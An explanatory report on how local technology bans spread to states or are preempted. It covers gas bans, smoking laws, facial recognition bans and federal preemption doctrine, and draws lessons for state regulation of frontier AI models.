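# Whether local technology bans spread upward or get preempted, and what this means for frontier AI

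## City, state and federal power over technology

In the United States, cities and states often restrict a new technology years before Congress does. Some of these rules spread from city to city and then into state law. Others return in weaker form, never take effect, or are overridden by a higher level of government that wants a single rule or none. This has happened with gas appliances, facial recognition and hiring software, and it is now happening with state laws on frontier AI models. Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time, and the statutes usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 operations.

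### Berkeley's gas ban and its copies

In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to prohibit gas piping in new buildings. Similar bans soon followed in dozens of other California cities and in Washington, Massachusetts, Oregon and New York, according to E&E News' *9th Circuit busts Berkeley's natural gas ban*. By May 2023 about 90 local governments and Washington State had moved to phase out gas and other fossil fuels in many new buildings, according to an advocacy group's count cited in Pew Charitable Trusts' *New York to Ban Fossil Fuels in New Buildings* (2023). Over the same period 23 states passed "energy choice" laws, which forbid such restrictions.

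On April 17, 2023, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the West Coast, held that Berkeley's natural gas ban conflicted with the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, a federal law on the energy efficiency of appliances. S&P Global (2023) reported that within three months Eugene, Oregon, had repealed its ban, Washington State had delayed its electric heating requirements, and cities across Southern California had rescinded or shelved theirs. In March 2024, Berkeley agreed to repeal its own ban under a settlement (Bloomberg Law, *Berkeley Agrees to Repeal Natural Gas Ban Per Settlement*, 2024).

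New York's bans have fared better in court. The city's Local Law 154 of 2021 forbids new residential buildings from burning any fuel that emits 25 kilograms or more of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units, which in effect rules out gas and oil appliances. On June 30, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both the city law and a similar state law. The city law has applied to new buildings under seven stories since January 2024. The state agreed to pause its own ban during the litigation (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court upholds New York gas appliance bans*). The industry has since taken its challenge to the Supreme Court (Cedar News, 2026, *Industry Brings Fight Over NYC Fossil Fuels Ban to Supreme Court*).

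A local technology rule can have five outcomes, and the gas bans had at least four of them. A rule *spreads* when other governments adopt it with its main duties intact, as those dozens of California cities did. It leads to a *weaker copy* when another government regulates the same subject but drops or softens the main duties, as several states did after San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A rule *stalls* when it fails to take hold but no one formally cancels it, either because a bill never gets a vote or because a government postpones or suspends a law it has already passed. A rule is *repealed* when the government that passed it withdraws it, and *preempted* when a higher government's law displaces it.

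These outcomes can cause one another. Eugene's repeal and Washington's delay came after the preemption of Berkeley's ordinance, so a count of repeals would exaggerate how often lawmakers changed their minds about gas. A suspended rule can also return to force. Morgan Hill, California, suspended its 2019 gas ban but did not revoke it. In January 2026, while the Trump administration was suing the city over the ban, the city's attorney explained the choice to the city council, saying, "The reason we keep those ordinances on the books is things change." S&P Global (2026) reported the remark and found several California cities in the same position.

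### Where cities get their power

The federal Constitution does not mention cities. A city has the powers its state gives it, and states have taken two opposite approaches to granting them. Under Dillon's Rule, a city may do only what the state has expressly allowed and what those express powers necessarily imply. The rule is named after John F. Dillon, an Iowa Supreme Court justice who set it out in an 1868 case, according to the explainer *Dillon's rule*. Under home rule, the state lets its cities legislate without asking permission each time. Missouri was the first state to adopt it, in 1875, for cities of more than 100,000 people, and California followed in 1879, according to Ballotpedia's *Home rule*. A city council in a home rule state can therefore ban a technology on its own, while one under Dillon's Rule may first need a state statute that allows it.

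Home rule protects cities much less once the state legislature objects. *The Balancing Act* (2023), published by ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, says that under either rule, "states ultimately decide their powers." ALEC has an interest in that conclusion, but the record mostly supports it. Some state constitutions do protect certain local matters from the legislature, but technology rules seldom qualify because a legislature can usually point to effects beyond the city limits.

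Texas took about six months to override a local ban on hydraulic fracturing, the high-pressure method of extracting oil and gas. Voters in Denton, a city of 121,000 people with more than 270 gas wells, passed the ban in November 2014. Opponents filed two lawsuits within twelve hours of the result, according to Ballotpedia's *City of Denton Fracking Ban Initiative (November 2014)*. Ballotpedia's *Texas House Bill 40 (2015)* records votes of 125 to 20 in the House and 24 to 7 in the Senate for a bill that took oil and gas regulation away from cities. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 18, 2015, and said it spared Texas "a patchwork quilt of regulations," Hart Energy reported. Denton had never enforced the ban, and its council repealed it a month after the signing.

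The patchwork argument recurs in almost every later dispute over technology rules, including those over AI, and both parties use it. Michigan's Democratic lawmakers overrode rural counties that were blocking solar projects, and West Virginia's Republican legislature stripped local governments of power over data centers, as E&E News' *Capital control* reported in April 2026. Since 2020, more than half of the states, with 47% of the country's population, have barred their cities from restricting utilities such as gas, according to *The natural gas industry, the Republican Party, and state preemption*. A Berkeley-style ban cannot start at city level in those states, whatever the federal courts decide.

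### How federal law displaces state law

Congress stands in a different relation to the states than a state does to its cities. It did not create them, and it holds only the powers that the Constitution lists. Within those powers, however, federal law wins. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes it "the supreme Law of the Land," whatever a state's own laws provide. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, sort the ways in which this happens into three types:

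| Type | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | A federal statute contains a clause that displaces state law | The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws on airline rates, routes and services |
| Field | Federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, even matching ones | States may not run their own registration schemes for foreign nationals |
| Conflict | Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one | A state may not require a warning on a generic drug's label when federal law forbids the maker to change the label |

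The gas cases were decided on an express clause, seemingly the simplest of the three, yet two appeals courts read it in opposite ways. The federal appliance law bars any state regulation "concerning the energy efficiency, energy use, or water use" of a product for which a federal standard is in force. The Ninth Circuit took "energy use" in its everyday sense. It reasoned that by barring people from connecting a gas stove, Berkeley had in effect set the stove's maximum energy use at zero, and that only the federal government may set that maximum.

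In *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit relied on the statute's definition of energy use as a quantity "determined in accordance with test procedures." The court reasoned that manufacturers measure this quantity before an appliance reaches a shop and nothing a buyer or city does later can change it, so a ban on installing the appliance does not regulate its energy use. The industry argued that, even so, the word "concerning" extended the statute to laws with a looser connection to energy use. The court answered that Congress had wanted to prevent fifty different efficiency standards, and that a choice between gas and electricity does not create that risk.

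The second reading has been gaining support. Eight Ninth Circuit judges argued for it in a 2024 dissent, and S&P Global noted that federal trial courts have largely followed them. Still, one contested phrase stopped much of the West Coast's building policy for about three years.

Courts can also settle close cases with the presumption against preemption, under which judges assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption clauses, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it does, so a state defending an AI law against such a clause could not count on the presumption.

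### Floors and ceilings

Much of the argument over federal technology bills is about how much stricter than the federal rule state laws may be. A *federal floor* sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a *federal ceiling* bars them from setting stricter rules.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and one state required a report within 3. If the federal rule were a floor, the state deadline would stand, and developers there would have to report by the third day. If it were a ceiling, the state deadline would be void, and developers would have until the fifteenth day. A 30-day state deadline would make no difference in either case, because the federal report would be due first.

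If Congress wrote the 15 days into law and said nothing about the states, a developer could satisfy both laws by reporting on day 3. The state deadline would be preempted only if a court decided that Congress had meant 15 days to be the strictest deadline anyone may set, which is one of the grounds for conflict preemption that Adkins and colleagues list. Drafters who care about the answer settle it in the statute, with either an express preemption clause, which makes the federal rule a ceiling, or a savings clause, which protects state laws from preemption and makes the federal rule a floor.

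### Congress may not give orders to state legislatures

Texas could order Denton to stop regulating, but under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress cannot give Texas the same order. The leading statement of the doctrine is the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting.

A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for a state to "authorize by law" betting on sports. The law relied on the states' own prohibitions instead of making sports betting a federal crime, and it let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue any state that lifted them. New Jersey legalized sports betting at casinos and racetracks in 2012 and lost in court. In 2014 it tried again by repealing part of its old prohibition, and lost again in the lower courts. The leagues pointed out that the Supreme Court's earlier commandeering cases had involved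 orders to act, to regulate radioactive waste in one and to run background checks on gun buyers in the other, while the betting law only told states what not to do. The Supreme Court called that distinction "empty" and held that Congress may not order a state legislature either to act or to refrain from acting.

The Court gave three main reasons. Dividing power between two levels of government protects individual liberty. Voters should be able to tell which government to blame for a rule. And Congress should bear the cost of its own programs instead of passing it to the states.

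The airline law, like the betting provision, reads like an order to states, since it provides that no state "shall enact or enforce any law" on rates, routes or services. But the Court looked at the effect of the law rather than its wording. It held that valid preemption must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private parties, by restricting them or by giving them rights. The airline law passes because it gives airlines a federal right to run their business free of state rules on those subjects. The betting provision neither gave anyone a right to take bets nor forbade anyone to take them, so a company that opened a sportsbook without state permission would not have broken it.

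In practice, the anti-commandeering doctrine limits the form of federal law more than its reach. *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA* (Dorf, 2018), published the week of the ruling, observed that Congress could achieve everything it had wanted by banning sports betting itself. But Congress would then have to pass the ban and take political responsibility for it. Within a year of the decision, six states had legalized sports betting, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)*.

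### A federal bar with nothing in its place

The doctrine matters for AI because some members of Congress have wanted to stop state AI laws without writing federal ones. The word "moratorium" causes confusion here because it refers to two opposite kinds of measure. A city's moratorium on new data centers is a temporary technology ban, because it suspends an activity for a set period. A *moratorium on state AI laws* is a federal bar on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, so it limits states' power to restrict the technology.

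In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on July 1, which Hung (2026) reads as a clear rejection of the idea. The moratorium's constitutionality remains in dispute. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that Congress likely cannot decline to regulate AI and also forbid the states to do so. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* noted that some scholars doubt even the narrow federal bar on internet taxes, first passed in 1998, would survive *Murphy*, and that the AI proposal reached into nearly every area of traditional state power.

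Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, takes the other side but calls broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. Riggs argues that *Murphy* requires a restriction or a right, not a regulatory scheme, and that a right can stand alone, as freedom of speech does. A bar on state AI laws would give people and companies a right not to be subject to such laws. A post at Reason similarly defends federal limits on state taxes on the grounds that they give private parties a right to be free of a certain kind of tax.

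The hardest case for Riggs is a moratorium that blocks only new laws. If California had already barred students from using AI to write essays and Montana had not, a freeze would let Montanans do what Californians could not, so it would be hard to name any conduct that federal law protects. Riggs answers that the right protects people from a kind of law, rather than protecting a kind of conduct. The airline law works the same way. Airlines still have to obey a state's laws against prostitution, even though these laws limit the "services" they can sell. The 2025 House text did not depend on this answer, because it barred the enforcement of existing state laws as well as new ones.

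Riggs's argument fits the text of *Murphy* better than the opponents' does. Two of the Court's three reasons are also much weaker here, because a ban on state AI laws would not make states pay for a federal program, and voters could easily see that Congress was responsible. The opponents' strongest argument is that the Court described the airlines' right as "subject only to certain (federal) constraints," while a ban on state AI laws without accompanying federal regulation might leave no specific federal constraints. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation came with it, but it has also never approved a clause with no accompanying regulation across a field as wide as AI.

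Congress has two ways to reduce the risk. It could phrase the bar as an immunity, as Riggs suggests, so that no person is civilly liable under a state AI law passed after a given date. The safer option is to impose real federal duties on developers and attach an express preemption clause to them. That would bring the statute much closer to ordinary preemption, but Congress would have to agree on the duties.

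## How rules pass from cities to states: findings from smoking laws

Political scientists call it *policy diffusion* when one government's adoption of a policy affects whether others adopt it. Smoking laws are the best-measured American case of diffusion from cities to states. Between 1975 and 2000, about half of larger U.S. cities and most states restricted smoking in some way, and two databases recorded when each acted.

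### Snowballs and pressure valves

A local law can affect a state legislature in two opposite ways, according to Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006). In a *snowball effect*, the local law shows that a policy is popular and workable, which makes a state law more likely. In a *pressure valve effect*, a state law becomes less likely because the local law has satisfied the people who most wanted the policy. Residents who have won smoke-free restaurants at home, for example, have less reason to lobby at the state capitol.

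Shipan and Volden looked for both effects in three kinds of law: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, which 40 states adopted during the period, restrictions on smoking in restaurants (32 states), and restrictions on selling cigarettes outside their original packs (31 states), which make it harder for children to buy them singly. They used event-history analysis, a method that estimates the chance of an event in a given year among those who have not yet experienced it. Each state supplies one observation per year for each kind of law and drops out once it adopts that law, which left 2,256 observations. In symbols, their central model is:

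ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂P + β₃(L × P) + β₄N + β₅S + γX

- p is the probability that a state adopts the law that year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96.
- L is the share of the state's population living in cities of more than 50,000 people that already have a similar law.
- P is the professionalism of the state legislature, an index that compares its pay, session length and staff with those of Congress. A score of 1 would mean a match.
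- N is the share of neighboring states that already have the law.
- S marks the packaging laws in the years after the Synar Amendment of 1992, which threatened to cut federal grants to states that did not curb tobacco sales to minors.
- X stands for everything else in the model, including the strength of the health and tobacco lobbies, the smoking rate, tobacco production, party control and the ideology of the state government.

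The effect of local laws in this model is β₁ + β₃P, so it can be negative in one state and positive in another. When Shipan and Volden left out the L × P term and estimated a single effect for all states, they could not distinguish it from zero. With the term included, β₁ was −4.54 and β₃ was 14.03. In a state whose legislature scored zero, each additional 1% of the population living under local laws therefore cut the odds of a state law by about 4%. Michigan's legislature scored about 0.5, so the effect there was −4.54 + 7.02 = 2.48, and each additional 1% raised the odds by about 2.5%.

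The two effects cancel out at a score of 0.32. The pressure valve effect dominates below 0.20 and the snowball effect dominates above 0.52, but the estimates between those scores are not statistically clear. Just over half of the states scored below 0.20 and about a third scored in between, so few scored high enough for the snowball effect to clearly dominate.

The restaurant laws show how large the difference could be. Here Shipan and Volden used legislators' annual salary, in 2000 dollars, as the measure of professionalism:

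| Legislators' salary | Yearly chance of a state law when no city has one | Yearly chance when half the population lives under local laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Shipan and Volden argue that full-time legislators have the staff to notice what cities are doing and the time to act on it. They also often want higher office, which gives them a reason to take a local idea statewide. Part-time legislators with few staff are more likely to regard the problem as solved once cities have acted.

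Where health advocates were strong at the state capitol, local laws could also make a state law more likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. Across all three kinds of law, the result was only marginally significant, and it came mostly from the packaging laws. In states where health groups were not among the 20 most influential lobbies, an additional 10% of the population under local youth-access laws cut the odds of a state packaging law by 56%. Where health groups ranked in the top 10, the same increase raised the odds by about 16%.

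Pressure from other governments had a more consistent effect. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59%. The federal Synar Amendment roughly tripled the odds of a packaging law.

The study's broad definition of adoption limits what it can show about upward spread. It counted any restaurant restriction, from a required nonsmoking section to a total ban. In 2000, no state had a comprehensive law against smoking in worksites, restaurants and bars, according to *State and Local Comprehensive Smoke-Free Laws for Worksites, Restaurants, and Bars*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some of the state laws in the data also preempted local ones. A snowball in this study could therefore end in a state law that was weaker than the cities' rules, or even one that stopped cities from going further.

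The other limit is that the pressure valve effect may partly reflect where advocates choose to campaign. Those who expect to lose at the state capitol may turn to cities instead, which would also produce many local laws and no state law. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the model controls for tobacco lobbying. Antismoking opinion alone doesn't explain the results either, because if it drove both city and state laws, local laws should predict more state laws everywhere, and they did not.

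### How rules move between cities

A state legislature has more local experience to draw on when many cities have adopted a rule. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, asked why cities follow one another, using the 675 largest US cities over the same period. They distinguished four mechanisms:

- *Learning*: a city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- *Economic competition*: a city holds back because it fears losing business to neighbors without the rule.
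- *Imitation*: a city copies a leading city in order to resemble it, whatever the policy's effects.
- *Coercion*: a state uses its own laws to change what its cities do.

Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. In the paper's example, a child who stays away from a hot stove after seeing someone burned by it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

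The first three can all produce the same pattern on a map, with neighboring cities adopting the same law. Shipan and Volden separated them by giving each mechanism its own measure:

| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already have the law | 49% higher for each additional 10% of the population |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own population | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation increase |
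| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a law, and whether it preempts local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with preemption |

These estimates come from testing each mechanism separately. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the imitation coefficient fell by more than half, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning from cities across the state. The coercion estimates barely changed.

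They then tested the theory's prediction that imitation fades faster than learning and competition. A city that wants to look like its larger neighbor should copy it quickly or not at all, while evidence about a policy stays useful and nearby cities remain competitors. When they replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by almost another half and was barely significant. The effects of learning and competition shrank by less than a quarter, and the effects of state laws also lasted.

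Coercion, in the form of preemption, deterred large and small cities alike, but the other mechanisms depended on city size. Larger cities learned more from other cities. The competition effect disappeared once a city's population reached about 147,000, and the imitation effect disappeared at about 1.2 million.

The learning result is less secure than the preemption result because the measure records only how much opportunity a city had to learn. A city that joined a statewide campaign without looking at any evidence would look the same in the data as one that had studied the evidence carefully. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that research showed the laws worked, but few technology rules have a similar record.

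### The tobacco industry turns to the states

The tobacco industry began campaigning for state laws preempting local tobacco rules in 1985, and the first passed that year, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025). The industry argued that preemption protected business owners' rights and kept local smoking rules from hurting restaurants and bars. CDC (1999) found that the number of preemptive laws rose sharply between 1993 and 1996. By then, 18 states barred local rules on secondhand smoke in government worksites, private worksites or restaurants.

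North Carolina's law shows that preemption could hold back considerable local demand for smoking rules. The law gave local governments three months to pass their own rules before it took effect. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before, according to research that Shipan and Volden cite.

CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites* reported that the number of states preempting local smoking rules in at least one of those three settings fell from 19 at the end of 2004, the highest of CDC's counts, to 12 at the end of 2009. Repeal sometimes led to many new local laws. In Illinois, 27 localities passed smoke-free workplace laws after the state lifted its preemption in the mid-2000s. In Nevada and Rhode Island, however, Chakraborty and colleagues found no local laws during preemption or after its repeal.

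Across the 18 states that preempted local workplace smoking rules at some point between 1999 and 2021, preemption was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities per state passing such a law each year. The study did not include states that never preempted, so it cannot show how active those 18 would have been without a history of preemption. Thirteen localities in Washington and nine in California still passed workplace smoking laws while preemption was in force, often by covering places that the state law had left out.

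Statewide protection also grew quickly. No state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in 2000, but 26 did in 2010 and 27 in 2015, counting the District of Columbia and including none in the Southeast. CDC estimated that the share of Americans protected by such state or local laws rose from under 3% to almost 50%. Preemption of other tobacco rules has been more durable. In 2022, 31 states still preempted some local tobacco law, the same number as in 2018, according to *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and the District of Columbia*, which tracks a federal health goal of reducing that number to zero.

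Preemption delayed smoke-free rules in many places but did not stop them nationally. Other industries have since obtained preemption faster. Tobacco companies took about 13 years to get local smoking rules preempted in 18 states, while 23 states passed laws preempting local gas bans within four years of Berkeley's ordinance.

### Debate in Congress without a law

Congress can influence states even when it passes no law. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015), in *Top-Down Federalism*, counted 98 days of congressional hearings and 403 bills on tobacco and health between 1975 and 2000. They combined these counts into a yearly index and tested whether a busy year in Congress affected state laws on smoking in government buildings and restaurants the following year.

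On average, a rise in the index made no difference, but it again had opposite effects in different states. In a state with a professionalism score of about 0.5, a one-unit rise increased the odds of a law on government buildings by about 50%. One unit is roughly one additional four-day hearing, or four more Senate bills. In states with scores near zero, such as New Hampshire and the Dakotas, the same rise cut the odds of a restaurant law by about 30%. Where health lobbyists made up about a fifth of all lobbyists in the state, a one-unit rise increased the odds by about 40% for government buildings and 30% for restaurants.

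McCann and colleagues think ambitious, well-staffed legislators use the publicity and ideas that Congress generates, while part-time legislators wait for Congress to deal with the problem. They acknowledge that Congress and the states may instead be responding to the same events, with some states slower to act. Their model controls for congressional activity in the current year, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

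They expect similar results wherever Congress is active but passes few laws, states pass many, and people disagree about the best policy. AI fits that description, but the effect could be weaker for AI because Congress has also debated blocking state AI laws, and a legislator who expects preemption has less reason to spend time on a bill.

### Do state AI laws spread in the same way?

The available studies of state AI laws show little sign that states follow their neighbors. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, ran an event-history analysis of AI laws from 2018 to 2022. Adoption by a neighboring or ideologically similar state had no significant effect. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, and there was weaker evidence that larger economies and unified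 Democratic control made adoption more likely.

This is weak evidence against diffusion. Only 27 of the 181 bills in the data became law, whereas Shipan and Volden studied 103 state adoptions of three smoking laws. The AI laws also had little in common. Alabama set up a body to promote AI development, while Colorado barred insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, and there is no reason to expect one law to lead to the other. The model also omits local laws, so it cannot detect a snowball or pressure valve effect.

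*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) compared pairs of states to see whether one followed the other, and found that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drove adoption, but geographic proximity did not. The result on professionalism does not directly match Shipan and Volden's 2006 study of smoking laws, in which professional legislatures were no more likely to pass smoking laws in general but were more likely to build on local ones.

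The wording of bills also suggests limited copying between states. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025) compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in their own state or filing duplicates in the same session. Kim found only limited reuse of text across states from one session to another and called the pattern "cautious or selective diffusion." Text comparisons miss some of the spread, though, because a legislature can borrow an idea without copying its wording.

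The mechanisms that spread smoking rules give reasons to expect frontier AI rules to spread differently, though they don't settle the question. Learning was easier with smoking because the results of a local law were visible. State policymakers in New York were reassured when restaurants stayed open and, in the words of an earlier study that Shipan and Volden quote, "smokers did not get carted off to jail." A law meant to prevent a rare AI disaster produces no such evidence, because nothing happens if it works, while its costs to developers are visible immediately.

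Competition would also work differently for AI. A restaurant owner who loses customers to a nearby town without a smoking ban can ask the state to extend the ban to that town. AI developers sell the same model nationwide, so a rule in one large state may affect what they do everywhere, and they want the same rules across the country. A federal law could provide that by adopting the states' requirements or by overriding them.

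Shipan and Volden suggest that local laws are more likely to snowball into state laws when cities have limited power over a problem, because a local law then solves only part of it. For example, a city can ban its own police from using facial recognition, but not the state police. Cities have even less power over the companies that train frontier models, so rules for those companies mostly begin with the states.

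The main question then becomes whether Congress copies states, rather than whether states copy cities. Shipan and Volden expected federal law to follow state law most often where national interest groups build on their local and state victories. They could not test this in the same way, because there are fifty state legislatures to compare but only one Congress.

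## Facial recognition: from city bans to weaker state limits

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces in a database. When police use it to identify an unknown suspect, it usually returns several possible matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person. About two dozen American cities have banned their police from using it. Most states that took up the subject limited police searches instead of banning them.

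### San Francisco's ordinance and its copies

San Francisco was the first city to pass a ban. Its Board of Supervisors approved it 8 to 1 on May 14, 2019, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. The ordinance, as the Board amended it later that year, makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or information that comes from it. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology as an automated or semi-automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying" someone by their face, so the ban also covers software that only suggests names to an officer.

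The ban changed little for the police at the time, since they said they were not using facial recognition. Businesses and residents could keep using the technology on their own cameras, and police could still use footage from those cameras, as TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* pointed out. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port are exempt.

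The ban was part of a wider law that required city departments to disclose their surveillance technology and get the board's approval before buying more. Police estimated that compliance would take two to four full-time employees. The city later loosened these procedures. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending the board a policy for it, and may continue after that unless the board votes the policy down. The facial recognition ban is still in the code, so in this one city the ban has lasted better than the approval requirement.

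Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were already considering bans when San Francisco voted, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. San Francisco's ban had no results yet, so the other cities cannot have been learning from it in Shipan and Volden's sense. A shared campaign is a more likely explanation, since the ACLU, a civil liberties group, was urging other communities to ban the technology too.

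Berkeley's draft ban closely followed San Francisco's. The version that a council committee approved in September 2019 repeated San Francisco's list of prohibited actions and added "request," which would stop city staff from asking another agency for a search. The committee also added an exception for evidence that may have come from facial recognition and "was not intentionally solicited" (City of Berkeley, 2019). Exceptions of this kind later became the main way around the bans.

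### Portland extends the ban to businesses

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, unanimously passed two ordinances. One immediately barred city bureaus from acquiring or using facial recognition. The other barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as stores, restaurants and hotels, starting January 1, 2021. The law firm Hunton (2020) described Portland as the first U.S. jurisdiction to ban private-sector use.

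Anyone a business injures by breaking the rule can sue for $1,000 per day for each violation, plus attorneys' fees, according to JD Supra's *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*. Illinois's biometric privacy law also has a *private right of action*, a provision that lets individuals, not only officials, sue under a law.

The second ordinance covered businesses, so it drew opponents that a police ban had not. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time and spent $12,000, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted one for evidence in robberies. The council kept a narrower exception for uses a business needs to comply with federal, state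 or local law.

New York City has been considering a similar rule, a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces. Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, reported in August that the bill had the support of a council majority and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. Portland's council had acted mainly on evidence that the software misidentifies women and people of color. The New York campaign also had a well-known target in Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used the technology to keep out lawyers with cases against the venue.

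### Counting the bans

Published counts of the city bans do not quite agree. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* put the number at roughly 18 by the end of 2020, with five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. The last figure is wrong. In April 2023 the Anchorage Assembly voted 10 to 1 to ban city agencies from using, acquiring or accessing facial recognition, and the same trade publication had covered that vote in Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. With Anchorage added and New Orleans, which repealed its ban in 2022, taken out, the figures run as follows:

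| Period | New city bans | Repeals | Approximate total in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | About 18 | None | 18 |
| 2021 | 5 | None | 23 |
| 2022 | None | 1 (New Orleans) | 22 |
| 2023 | 1 (Anchorage) | None | 23 |

The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, also listed 23 localities in December 2025. The match is partly coincidental, because the guide includes local laws that only set conditions on the technology. Still, both counts suggest that the bans stopped spreading after 2021 and that most survived.

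State counts differ for a similar reason. The same guide found 13 states with laws specifically on facial recognition. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, counted 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from one in 2017 and a dozen in 2022. That count includes New Jersey, where the rule comes from a court decision rather than a statute. A count that included general biometric data laws, many of which apply to companies, would be higher than either.

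### Virginia, New Orleans and California reverse course

Virginia's 2021 law effectively banned local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition by requiring express authorization from the state legislature. It did not cover the state police. Eight months after the law was enacted, Democrats and Republicans in the legislature voted together to replace it. Under the new terms, described in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, police may in some situations use the software to identify someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. They may also use it to identify witnesses, victims and bodies, but not to monitor people. The software must have an error rate of no more than 2% for every demographic group in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The new law took effect in July 2022.

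New Orleans repealed its 2020 ban the same month, after its police chief personally pushed for the change. The new policy limited searches to violent crimes and missing persons. From October 2022 to July 2023, the period for which figures exist, police made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men or boys and one to identify a Black woman or girl. They canceled one request and denied another. The remaining 13 searches produced five possible identities, two of them bad matches, and no arrests.

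In January 2025, Laperruque wrote that there were no documented cases of American police scanning crowds with facial recognition, as opposed to searching for one person in a picture. That May, The Washington Post (2025) reported on live facial recognition cameras in New Orleans, which already had limits on the technology. A rule about which crimes justify a search is hard to apply to a camera that checks every passing face, because the camera searches before anyone has named a crime or a suspect.

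For three years, California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras, but the law expired in January 2023 because the legislature did not renew it. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had co-sponsored the ban with the ACLU's support, then proposed a bill that would have permitted some police use. The ACLU backed a rival bill to extend the body-camera ban through 2034. By the start of 2025, California had neither renewed nor replaced the ban.

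### Rising crime or lobbying?

In May 2022, Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* gave two reasons for the reversals: a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. The rise in crime fits the timing, since all three governments reconsidered within about a year, and it helps explain why both parties in Virginia wanted a change. But most cities kept their bans through the same period, and Anchorage passed a new one, so rising crime alone was not enough to cause a reversal.

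The best evidence for lobbying comes from Virginia. Clearview AI, a company that built its database by collecting photographs from social media, hired six lobbyists there while the legislature was rewriting the law. This shows that Clearview tried to influence the law, but not that it succeeded. Amazon lobbied in Portland and lost, and in New Orleans the most visible advocate of repeal was the police chief.

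The design of the original laws probably mattered as much as crime or lobbying. California's ban would expire unless renewed, and Virginia's legislators saw theirs as temporary. Only New Orleans reversed a ban that was neither due to expire nor seen as temporary. Crime may explain why lawmakers were receptive in 2022, while lobbying may have helped shape Virginia's replacement for its ban. The evidence does not support a firmer ranking because there are only three cases and no careful comparison with cities that kept their bans.

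### What reached the states

By the end of 2024, four main safeguards had spread among the states, along with accuracy standards in two of them. Laperruque's list gives these numbers:

| Safeguard | Number of states | States |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest on a match alone | 7 | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Searches only for serious crimes | 6 | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
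| Notice to defendants | 5 | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
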